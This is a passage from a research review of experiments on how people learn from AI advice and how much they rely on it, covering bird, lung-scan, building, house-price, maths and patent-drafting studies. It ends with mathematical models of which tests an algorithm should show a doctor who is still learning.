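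The timing of the measurements also makes it hard to tell whether learning improved reliance. Schemmer and colleagues measured reliance during the 16 trials, before the second test that completed their measure of learning. A participant may have learned early on and then relied on the AI more appropriately, as the researchers suggest. But reliance could also affect learning, since someone who rejects a wrong suggestion avoids learning the wrong name for that bird and may do better on the second test. More attentive participants might also do better at both. Because the experiment randomised only who saw examples, it supports a causal claim about the effect of examples on learning, but not about the effect of learning on reliance.

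The experiment also did not compare learning and mental models of the AI as explanations. The researchers never asked participants when they thought the AI was likely to be right. They treated the direct paths from examples to reliance as a sign of a better mental model, but those paths could also reflect participants matching photographs on the spot or following the AI more blindly. The estimates for the direct paths were also imprecise, so their lack of significance is not evidence that mental models were unimportant.

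### Opposite results in the two groups

Schemmer and colleagues were surprised that learning had no overall link to RAIR, so they fitted the model to each group separately.

| Path | Advice alone | Advice and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning → RSR | 0.08 (p < 0.01) | 0.04 (p = 0.14) |
| Learning → RAIR | −0.06 (p = 0.08) | 0.05 (p = 0.05) |

People who learned more accepted more of the AI's corrections in the examples group but fewer in the advice-alone group. These associations cancelled out when the researchers combined the groups. The two estimates differ by more than expected from chance (p ≈ 0.01, judging by the published values), but the researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the main results.

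They conclude that people need to learn a certain amount before learning improves RAIR. An experiment with two groups can't establish such a threshold. People in the two groups also saw different things, and may have reached the same learning score in quite different ways.

The results for RSR are harder to reconcile with the mediation hypothesis. The link between learning and RSR was significant only among people who saw advice alone, and that group learned nothing on average. One explanation may be that the learning score partly reflects skill people already had. However, the difference between 0.08 with advice alone and 0.04 with examples could be chance, so it doesn't show that the link was weaker with examples.

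### Automation bias as a rival path

Schemmer and colleagues attribute the negative link to RAIR to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it. People who saw only advice had no reliable way to learn, so some may have copied the AI, which raises RAIR. On this reading, people in this group with higher learning scores were those who copied less.

To check this, the researchers counted how often each person followed the AI. With advice alone, people with higher learning scores followed it less often (p = 0.02). With examples, there was no such relationship. This is consistent with automation bias, but skill could produce the same result, because the AI was wrong on half the trials and someone who could recognise the birds had good reason to follow it less. Copying may also have caused the poor learning, since people who accepted the AI's mistakes were practising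 the wrong answers.

The researchers also use automation bias to explain why examples did not significantly raise RSR overall. Examples might teach people about birds but also make the AI more persuasive, and the two effects could cancel out. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their estimates don't support it. If examples had made people accept more wrong advice, the direct path from examples to RSR should have been negative, but it was 0.04. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

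Stronger evidence for automation bias comes from another experiment with photographs from the same bird collection. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* tested 274 people on 12 photographs, seven of which the AI identified correctly. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Some saw no explanation, some saw the two training photographs most similar to the bird according to the classifier, some saw the important parts of the picture highlighted, and some saw both kinds of explanation.

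| | No explanation | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 79.3% |
| First answers right | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| Final answers right | 66.9% | 65.4% |

With similar photographs, people accepted more corrections but also gave up more right answers. Their accuracy rose by about seven points after the advice, the same as without an explanation. When the researchers combined the two groups that saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, RSR was significantly lower than with no explanation. People seem to have followed the AI more without becoming better at telling when it was right.

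This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the examples were different. The similar photographs had no labels, so they could teach less about the species. They also often showed the same species as the AI's suggestion, which might make a wrong suggestion look convincing. Schemmer and colleagues gave each example a correct label and always included a competing species. Either difference could explain why RSR was lower with examples in one experiment and higher, though not significantly, in the other. Participants in the later experiment also had reference pictures of every species throughout, so even those without explanations could check the advice against them.

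The later experiment also tested how well people could predict the AI's suggestions on four new photographs. When the AI was wrong, people who saw examples that clearly matched its suggestion predicted it 33.6 percentage points more accurately than people who saw equally good highlighting. Yet examples did not make their reliance more appropriate, which requires judging whether a suggestion is right rather than predicting what it will be.

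Written explanations had a similar effect on reliance in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help people override wrong advice. Neither that experiment nor the later bird experiment measured people's unaided skill before and after the advice, so neither shows whether learning could have offset the extra reliance.

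Skill may not always protect people from persuasive examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* also describes an earlier bird study by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled when the AI was wrong but the examples matched its suggestion. This finding weakens the analogy behind the original hypothesis, that people who learn the task will correct the AI as experts do.

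### What the same researchers did next

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only one study, with one task and one kind of explanation. They note that answering before seeing the advice may change how people respond to it, and they call for controlled experiments that separate the benefits of learning from automation bias. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but members of the group have since studied parts of the chain from learning to reliance to team performance.

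In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024) used labelled examples only for teaching. They taught 249 novices to recognise cancer in mammograms. In each of ten rounds, participants studied one image with cancer and one without, both correctly labelled, and then classified four new images without feedback. For half the participants, the examples also highlighted the areas that had influenced an AI's classification.

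Both groups improved significantly, mostly in the first three rounds. By the last round, participants classified 82% of images correctly without highlighting and 85% with it. The overall benefit of highlighting had a p-value of 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the researchers call it significant. The evidence is clearer that novices improved after seeing only a few labelled images. Every participant saw examples, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of practice, but practice without examples had produced no measurable improvement in the bird experiment.

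The mammogram images were clear cases, and the researchers used only examples that the AI had classified correctly. Participants received no advice on the images they had to classify, so the study could not measure reliance. *(X)AI as a Teacher* (Spitzer, Goutier and colleagues, 2024), an exploratory study, also found that novices improved with this kind of learning system.

A later experiment came closer to the original design. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants took a test of six buildings, classified 12 more with or without help from a large language model, then took another test of six without help. The AI's advice was always right, but for one group its explanations were wrong. For example, it might correctly identify a building as Art Nouveau but justify the answer with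 features of another style.

| Help during the 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Final test | Change from first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

Here, people learned from advice alone. Those who received correct explanations had the highest final score, but they had also started with a higher score, and they improved no more than people who saw only advice. In the bird experiment, people learned nothing from advice alone. The tasks differed in many ways, but the accuracy of the advice could plausibly explain the different results. An AI that is always right gives learners a correct label for every building, much as the labelled examples did for birds. When half the labels are wrong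 and learners aren't told which ones, they need another way to find out the correct answers.

The experiment could not test whether this learning improved reliance, because measuring RSR requires wrong advice and the AI gave none. The researchers also interpret the fall in accuracy after the AI's removal as a sign that its support harmed people's retention of the skill. But accuracy with the AI included answers that people had copied from it, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if they forgot nothing. The improvement between the two unaided tests is a better measure of what they learned.

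Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, wrong explanations did not significantly reduce that improvement, but they did seem to affect what people understood. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had received wrong explanations scored 54.6%, and those who had received only advice scored 62.4% (p = 0.046 after correction). A person can therefore learn to name buildings correctly while picking up false ideas about how the styles differ. The bird experiment measured only correct naming, so it could not have detected this.

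## How the form of AI help changes skill and reliance

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The 576 participants were medical trainees, new to reading scans, who learned to judge from a CT scan whether a lung nodule was cancerous. Unlike the AI in the building experiment, the AI here sometimes gave wrong advice.

### Training with the AI and diagnosing with it

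All 336 participants in Study 1 attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, then diagnosed 30 new scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly decided who had AI help in the workshop and, separately, who had it on the 30 scans, which made four groups of 84. The AI outlined the nodule in green, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and location.

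| AI help | Accuracy | Cancers found | Benign scans cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 79% | 57% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 75% | 67% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 71% | 80% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83% | 79% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because half the scans were cancerous.)

Novices who had AI help only in the workshop later diagnosed about one more scan in 30 correctly than novices who never had AI help (p = 0.034). They did this without the AI, so they had learned something about the task. Help during diagnosis raised accuracy more, and help at both stages raised it most.

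No group achieved complementary team performance. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI alone got 25 of the 30 scans right (83.3%). The best group scored two percentage points lower.

Participants saw the AI's estimate alongside the scan and did not give their own answer first, so nobody can calculate their RSR or RAIR. He, Li and colleagues instead compared how often the two groups with AI help during diagnosis departed from its advice. The group that had also trained with the AI departed from right advice 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the other group, and from wrong advice 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7%.

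Across 30 scans, novices who trained with the AI corrected about 3.3 of its 5 errors but rejected 3.9 of its 25 right answers, so they were less accurate than the AI alone. Those who trained without it also corrected about 3.3 errors but rejected 5.7 right answers. Training with the AI therefore helped only because novices followed its right advice more often.

This looks like better discernment, because people who simply followed all advice more often would also have accepted more wrong advice. But the AI was wrong on only five scans. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in how often people departed from wrong advice runs from 7.6 points lower to 5.2 points higher, so it is still just about possible that people followed all advice more often.

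He, Li and colleagues see stronger evidence of discernment in a second analysis, which counts the AI's verdict as "cancer" only if its estimate reached 95%. By that standard, novices who trained with the AI disagreed with its wrong verdicts more often, 81% of the time compared with 71%. But the stricter cutoff raises the number of wrong verdicts from 5 to 13, and at least eight of those were cancers that the AI had rated between 50% and 95% likely. The analysis therefore counts a novice who saw an estimate of 80% and answered "cancer" as overriding the AI, when she was agreeing with it.

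The effect of each kind of help clearly depended on the other only for recall, the share of cancers found. Help only during diagnosis made novices miss more cancers. They also missed more with help only in the workshop, but that difference could be due to chance. With both kinds of help, recall was 17 percentage points higher than the two separate effects would predict. Overall accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than predicted, which could easily be due to chance.

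Besides teaching novices to read scans, the workshop may also have made them more willing to trust the AI's estimates, because they watched ten cases with those estimates and had a chance to see how good they were. The experiment randomised the training, so it is stronger evidence than the bird experiment's correlation between learning and RSR. But it can't show whether novices followed more of the AI's correct advice because they had learned the task or learned about the AI.

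Novices' self-assessment also seemed to improve. The gap between their average confidence and their accuracy was 13.6 points without any AI help and 10.2 points after AI help only in the workshop. If these novices were overconfident to begin with and their confidence didn't change, the 3.2-point rise in their diagnostic accuracy would explain nearly all of the 3.4-point drop in the gap.

### Taking the AI away after 15 scans

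Study 2 tested whether people can learn from an AI while using it for real diagnoses. Its 240 new participants were split into three groups of 80. One group never had AI help. Another had full help on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. A third had help only in the workshop, where the AI showed the outlined nodule and the probability of cancer but not the seven features.

Everyone diagnosed the last 15 scans unaided. The group that had worked without AI help scored 77.8%, while the group that had used the AI until then scored 87.7%, or about one and a half more scans right. Using the AI therefore left people more skilled, at least for the rest of the session. The researchers didn't test them again later.

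While they had the AI, these novices went against its advice 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. At those rates, they would have beaten the AI on the first 15 scans if it made at least three of its five errors on them. He, Li and colleagues don't report how the errors were spread across the 30 scans. The novices' later accuracy of 87.7% also can't safely be compared with the AI's 83.3%, because the AI's figure covers all 30 scans.

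The group with the reduced workshop help scored 82.4%, so a scan paired with a probability was enough to teach people something. Their gain of 4.7 points was larger than the 3.2 points from the fuller workshop help in Study 1, although He, Li and colleagues describe it as smaller. The two studies used different participants and sets of scans, so this comparison doesn't show that less information is better, but it gives no sign that listing the features helped.

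### Shared mistakes and second opinions

Hospitals often ask for a second opinion, or put a difficult case to a committee. Extra opinions help most when people make different mistakes. If three people are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority vote of three people who are each right 71% of the time would be right about 80% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 71% of the time if they all went wrong on the same scans.

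He, Li and colleagues simulated this by combining the answers of every possible trio within each group.

| AI help | One novice | Three voting | Three with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Study 1: workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Study 1: diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Study 1: both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Study 2: none | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
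| Study 2: first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Study 2: reduced, workshop only | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

In Study 1, voting added 7.1 points for novices who had AI help only during diagnosis, compared with 2.3 points for those who had it only in the workshop. Workshop help made individuals more accurate but did not make a second opinion more useful. Study 2 showed the same pattern on the last 15 scans, when nobody had the AI. Novices who had used the AI on earlier scans gained more from voting than those who had only trained with it.

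For each mistake, the researchers also counted how many others in the same group of 84 got the same scan wrong. The average was 47 without AI help, 41 with workshop help, 26 with help during diagnosis and 21 with both. This count falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if the mistakes are no more varied, so the voting results are better evidence about diversity.

Although the novices all saw the same AI, they rarely copied the same errors from it, because it was wrong on only five scans and they usually rejected its advice on those. With AI help only during diagnosis, they made about 7.4 mistakes each, about 5.7 of them by rejecting correct advice, probably on different scans for different people. If they had all copied the AI on every scan, they would have shared its five errors, and combining three opinions would have been no more accurate than using one. Some of the diversity in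 their answers therefore came from imperfect reliance on the AI.

When their votes were combined, three novices with AI help at both stages scored 88.8%, compared with 83.3% for the AI alone and 70.5% for three novices without AI help. The group therefore achieved complementary performance, although the average person with AI help did not outperform the AI alone. The committees were simulated, and real members who discussed a case might influence one another.

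These results concern how much different people's mistakes overlap. Whether one person working with the AI can achieve complementary team performance (CTP) depends on how much her mistakes overlap with the AI's, which the experiments did not measure.

### Models that people can and cannot see into

Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguished more directly between learning from the AI and learning about it. Their 288 participants predicted house prices with help from machine-learning models. Some models were transparent, showing people the rule behind each prediction, and these rules varied in complexity. Others were black boxes that hid the rule.

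With numerical predictions, a person doesn't have to accept or reject advice outright. She can give it a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{final estimate} = w \times \text{AI's estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{own estimate}$$

Suppose a buyer's estimates are typically off by \$40,000 and the AI's by \$20,000, and that their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If $h$ and $a$ are these typical errors, the typical error of the final estimate is

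$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2h^2 + w^2a^2}$$

and the best weight is $h^2/(h^2+a^2)$, or 0.8. The table shows what she gains from each kind of learning if she starts by giving the AI a weight of only 0.25.

| What she learns | Own error | Weight on the AI | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | \$40,000 | 0.25 | \$30,400 |
| How much weight the AI deserves | \$40,000 | 0.80 | \$17,900 |
| How to price houses | \$20,000 | 0.25 | \$15,800 |
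| Both | \$20,000 | 0.50 | \$14,100 |

As people get better at a task, they should give the AI's advice less weight. Someone who learns about both the task and the AI should therefore end up following the advice less than someone who learns only about the AI.

Jiang and colleagues found that transparent models, particularly those that used few features, helped people make better predictions on their own later. With black-box models and more complex transparent ones, people instead learned to weight the AI's advice better, because they were less inclined to discount it without good reason.

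The best design therefore depended on a person's initial ability. Less able participants did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, which offered some of both benefits. More able participants did best with a black box. They had less to learn about pricing houses and were more prone to discount good advice.

This result complicates the usual case for transparency, but hiding the model's reasoning may have led people to follow more of the advice without making them better at judging which advice to follow. That could do harm with a less trustworthy AI.

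Transparency also carries a risk that isn't shown in the buyer's table. If the buyer learns by adopting the model's rule, her errors will start to match the AI's. In the extreme case, the two always give the same estimate, and the final error is \$20,000 however she weights them. That is much better than the \$30,400 she started with, but worse than the \$17,900 she could have reached by keeping her own cruder method and weighting the AI's estimates properly.

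People may also fail to learn anything from working with an AI. In *Do We Learn From Each Other*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments in which people and an AI classified emotions with similar, moderate accuracy. Each side could learn from the other and then do better alone, but this did not happen spontaneously. The effects of the AI's feedback and the order of the work varied with people's cognitive reflection, or their tendency to question a first intuition, and some effects were potentially harmful.

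### When help weakens learning

The best-known evidence of harm comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students one of two versions of GPT-4, or neither. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students were from a Turkish high school and attended four 90-minute sessions.

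During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. Once the AI was taken away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to work without AI. How well someone performs with an AI is thus a poor guide to what they have learned.

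Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar losses among adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an assistant that already had each solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%.

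That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants in the AI group who had got their answers from the assistant. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the practice. The gap fell from 17 points to 6 (71% compared with 77%) but remained significant.

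In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had scored similarly on the initial test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

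The final scores may also reflect effort as much as skill. Participants received the same payment however many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem. In the first experiment, participants who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was smaller and could be due to chance.

Some other experiments find a loss and others don't. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which software developers wrote some code and took a quiz about it minutes later. Those who had worked with AI scored almost two letter grades lower, and the gap was largest in debugging. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who requested AI help did worse after it was gone, but people who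 found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for it.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better on all three tasks, but afterwards showed no detectable gain in knowledge when they answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The study gives no sign that they lost knowledge either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions another experiment that detected neither lasting learning nor a loss of skill.

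### Evidence from working professionals

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI drafting assistant and followed all 133 for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that drafts written with the AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better if they had used the AI. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out.

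Autor concludes that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but the evidence about junior lawyers is too thin to support that conclusion. Only 91 lawyers completed the whole experiment. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), the senior lawyers' advantage was 0.45 standard deviations, but only 24 juniors did the unaided review, seven of them from the group without AI. With groups that small, the study could miss a true gain or loss of almost a full standard deviation, so the juniors may have benefited as much as the seniors. Google paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors.

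In medicine, the evidence of skill loss is weaker still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination and detect advanced growths less often, but neither measure fell significantly.

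Most of this research measures only unaided performance, so it covers how AI design affects learning but not how learning then affects reliance and team performance. People who have lost some skill might become worse at catching an AI's errors, and the programmers' weakness in debugging makes that plausible. But Liu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, could not test whether people who had practised less would accept more wrong advice, because their assistant had the correct solutions.

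### What people still had to do themselves

He, Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in what the AI leaves for the user to do. A student can copy a solution without thinking about the problem. But the novices in their study always had the scan in front of them and had to give their own diagnosis, so they could compare what they saw with the AI's estimate.

| Task | What the AI supplied | What people still had to do | Later, without AI |
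|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans, Study 2 | Outline, features and probability | Examine the scan and decide | 10 points better |
| School maths, GPT Base | Full solutions on request | Decide whether to copy or work it out | Grades 17% lower |
| School maths, GPT Tutor | Help that withheld the answer | Work out the answer | Loss largely avoided |
| Fractions, second experiment | Full solutions on request | Enter an answer | 6 points worse |

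The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor supports this explanation, because the students and lessons were alike. But an AI can sometimes teach without withholding answers. A novice could have copied the AI's diagnosis as easily as a student copies the answer to a fraction problem, by answering "cancer" whenever the estimate passed 50%. The novices often went against correct advice, which shows that many weren't doing this. They also had a reason to think for themselves, since the top 3% won a prize worth about 40% of the minimum monthly stipend for master's students, while the people solving fractions earned nothing extra for correct answers.

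Writing practice is another exception. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. But they did no better than people who had only read an AI-written letter that they could not edit. People seem to have learned from the good example, much as participants in the bird experiment may have learned from labelled photographs. *Coach not crutch* (2025), a later version, reports an advantage over unaided practice on a test one day later.

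The results also depend on what people would have learned without the AI. In the fraction experiments, people immediately saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. Those without AI made more mistakes and so saw more corrections, while those who copied from the assistant missed that practice. Novices who diagnosed lung scans alone apparently got no such corrections, so an AI that was right five times out of six gave them information they could not otherwise get. This also fits the building experiment, where people learned from advice that was always right and those who practised alone did not improve. An AI that helps beginners learn when they have no other feedback could therefore hold them back if they had a good teacher.

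## Choosing what to show a person who is still learning

The help that makes people most accurate today may leave them little chance to improve. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their mathematical model, the AI chooses which information a person sees, and the person makes the prediction without a recommendation from the AI.

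The main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of a bacterial infection. She can order only a few tests, and an algorithm chooses them. The algorithm has learned from a lot of data how each result relates to the risk, while the doctor interprets results using her own, less accurate beliefs. The algorithm might choose a precise new blood test that she doesn't yet know how to read, or a cruder throat culture that she has used for years.

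### The cost of hiding a test and of misreading it

In the model, the true outcome is a weighted sum of test results:

$$y = c + \sum_i a_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of test $i$, $a_i$ is its true weight and $c$ is a constant. The results are independent of one another and share a common scale, with mean zero and variance one. The doctor has her own weight $h_i$ for each test, and she assumes an average result for any test she doesn't see. If she has the right constant, her expected squared error is

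$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{hidden}} a_i^2 + \sum_{\text{shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2$$

Hiding a test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's loss, while showing it adds the square of the difference between her weight and the true one. If the true weight is positive, showing the test helps only when her weight is between zero and twice the true one. Outside that range, she weighs the test much too heavily or in the wrong direction, and would do better without it.

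Noti and colleagues illustrate this with three tests.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Cost if hidden | Cost if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore show only tests 2 and 3, for a loss of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. With all three tests, her loss would be 0.2525, which is worse than her loss of 0.14 with no tests.

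To choose well, the algorithm needs the doctor's weights as well as the true ones. If it used 0.5 as her weight on test 1, it would calculate a loss of only 0.04 from showing the test and would wrongly include it. Noti and colleagues prove that such wrong estimates do harm only if they change which tests the algorithm selects. The harm is then at most the sum of the algorithm's errors in valuing the tests it wrongly included or left out.

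### When teaching pays

Now suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. The table shows her total loss under two policies.

| Patients so far | Tests 2 and 3 only | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

If she never sees test 1, she loses 0.09 on every patient after the first. If she sees all three tests, she does badly once and then makes no more errors. Teaching her about test 1 therefore gives a lower total loss from the third patient onward.

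This comparison gives every patient equal weight. Noti and colleagues also allow the designer to care less about later patients, using a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A loss that occurs $t$ patients from now counts only $\delta^t$ times as much as the same loss today. Teaching test 1 costs an extra 0.16 on the first patient and saves 0.09 on each later one, so it is worthwhile if

$$0.09\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.09\,\delta}{1-\delta} > 0.16$$

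which holds when $\delta$ is above 0.64. One can also read $\delta$ as the chance that there will be another patient. On that reading, teaching pays if the doctor can expect to see more than about 2.8 patients in all.

The two policies also prepare her differently for working alone. Suppose the algorithm becomes unavailable after many patients and she starts ordering all three tests. She still makes no errors if she has learned all of them. But if she has seen only tests 2 and 3, her loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because she still overreacts to test 1.

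Slower learning makes teaching more expensive. Suppose that each use of a test leaves a fraction $w$ of the doctor's error in its weight. Showing test 1 then pays if

$$\frac{a_1^2}{1-\delta} > \frac{(a_1-h_1)^2}{1-\delta w^2}$$

If each use halves her error, $\delta$ must exceed 0.70. If each use removes only a tenth of it, $\delta$ must exceed 0.90, and she does worse with test 1 than without it for the first five patients.

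A limit on the number of tests also raises the threshold. If the doctor can order only one test per patient, teaching test 1 means giving up test 2, which she already reads perfectly. If she learns test 1 in one use, her loss would be 0.30 on the first patient and 0.05 on each later one, compared with 0.10 on every patient with test 2. Teaching test 1 would then be worthwhile only if $\delta$ is above 0.8.

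### Why the best selection stays the same

Noti and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that shows the same tests to every patient, so the algorithm never needs to begin with familiar tests and introduce harder ones later.

In the three-test example, this is because the lesson requires the doctor to misread test 1 once, whether on the first patient or the fifth, and waiting only delays the benefit. The algorithm should therefore teach the lesson immediately if its benefit outweighs the harm of that misreading, and otherwise never teach it.

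The general proof also covers cases where only a limited number of tests can be used at once. Suppose the algorithm is about to permanently replace one set of tests with another. If using the old set for one more patient is better than switching now, then using it for the patient after that is at least as good, because the doctor has become better at reading the old set and no better at reading the new one. The algorithm therefore gains nothing by planning a later switch.

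Noti and colleagues also show how the best selection depends on patience ($\delta$) and the speed of learning. As $\delta$ rises, the best selection becomes more informative, meaning that the sum of its squared true weights increases. Above some value of $\delta$, the algorithm should choose the most informative tests, however badly the doctor reads them at first. A doctor who makes most of her progress early can also benefit from a more informative selection than one who makes the same progress later.

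These findings apply when the algorithm must choose tests before it knows their results. An algorithm that already has a patient's full record could choose different facts to highlight for each patient. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this case for a person who doesn't learn over time. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, highlighting up to ten facts chosen separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with highlighting the same facts for every home. The advantage comes from pointing out what is surprising about a particular home, which an algorithm can't do with tests that nobody has run yet.

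### When one test hints at another

Medical test results are often correlated. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, show that a fixed selection can then perform very badly. The doctor in their model uses the results she sees to estimate the ones she doesn't. If two markers of inflammation usually rise together, a high result on one makes her assume a high result on the other. Her mistaken beliefs about a hidden test then distort her predictions, which doesn't happen when the tests are independent.

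A simplified version of their proof shows the problem. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and the doctor can order only one per patient. Test 1 has a true weight of 1, which she knows. Test 2 provides no information about the disease beyond what test 1 provides, so its true weight is 0, but she gives it a weight of −1. She will correct this mistake after using test 2 once.

| What the algorithm shows | Loss on first patient | Loss on each later patient |
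|---|---|---|
| Always test 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always test 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Test 2 once, then test 1 | 1.75 | 0 |

When the doctor sees only test 1, a high result makes her assume a fairly high result on test 2, which she wrongly finds reassuring, so she underestimates the risk. Showing her test 2 once corrects this belief, and a policy that does so comes out ahead from the eighth patient. The algorithm should therefore choose test 2 as one patient's only test, even though it has no diagnostic use beyond test 1.

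Guan and colleagues prove that whenever any tests are correlated, there are cases in which the loss from the best fixed selection can become arbitrarily many times larger than the loss from the best policy overall as $\delta$ approaches 1.

Under the better policy, called "explore-then-commit", the algorithm first shows a variety of tests and later settles on a fixed set. In most uses of this idea, an algorithm explores to identify the best option. Here the algorithm already has that information and varies the tests so that the doctor can learn.

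### How much correlation it takes

Guan and colleagues solve one case exactly. Two tests have equal true weights and a correlation of $\rho$, and the doctor initially ignores both. She sees one test per patient, and each use divides her error in that test's weight by $\alpha$. The algorithm should always show the same test if the correlation is below

$$\rho^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta/\alpha^2}}$$

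and should alternate between the tests if it is above. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 2$, so that each use halves her error, the threshold is

$$\rho^* = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.775}} \approx 0.36$$

To see what happens on either side of the threshold, give both tests a true weight of 1 and suppose that nothing else affects the outcome. The total discounted losses are:

| Correlation | Always the same test | Alternating |
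|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.6 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

At a correlation of 0.6, alternating is worse at first. On the second patient, the doctor's loss is 2.33 if she switches to the other test and 1.85 if she uses the same one again. But her loss eventually falls to 0.64 per patient if she alternates, compared with 1.00 if she never sees the second test. At a correlation of 0.2, the hidden test affects her predictions too little to justify learning about it.

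The threshold falls to 0.12 with more patience ($\delta = 0.99$). It rises to 0.61 with slower learning, if $\delta$ is 0.9 and each use removes only a tenth of her error.

In this example the algorithm alternates forever, which is an exception to Guan and colleagues' summary that any optimal policy explores and then commits. It alternates because the two tests are exactly equally useful. If one test has even a slightly larger true weight, the best policy eventually commits.

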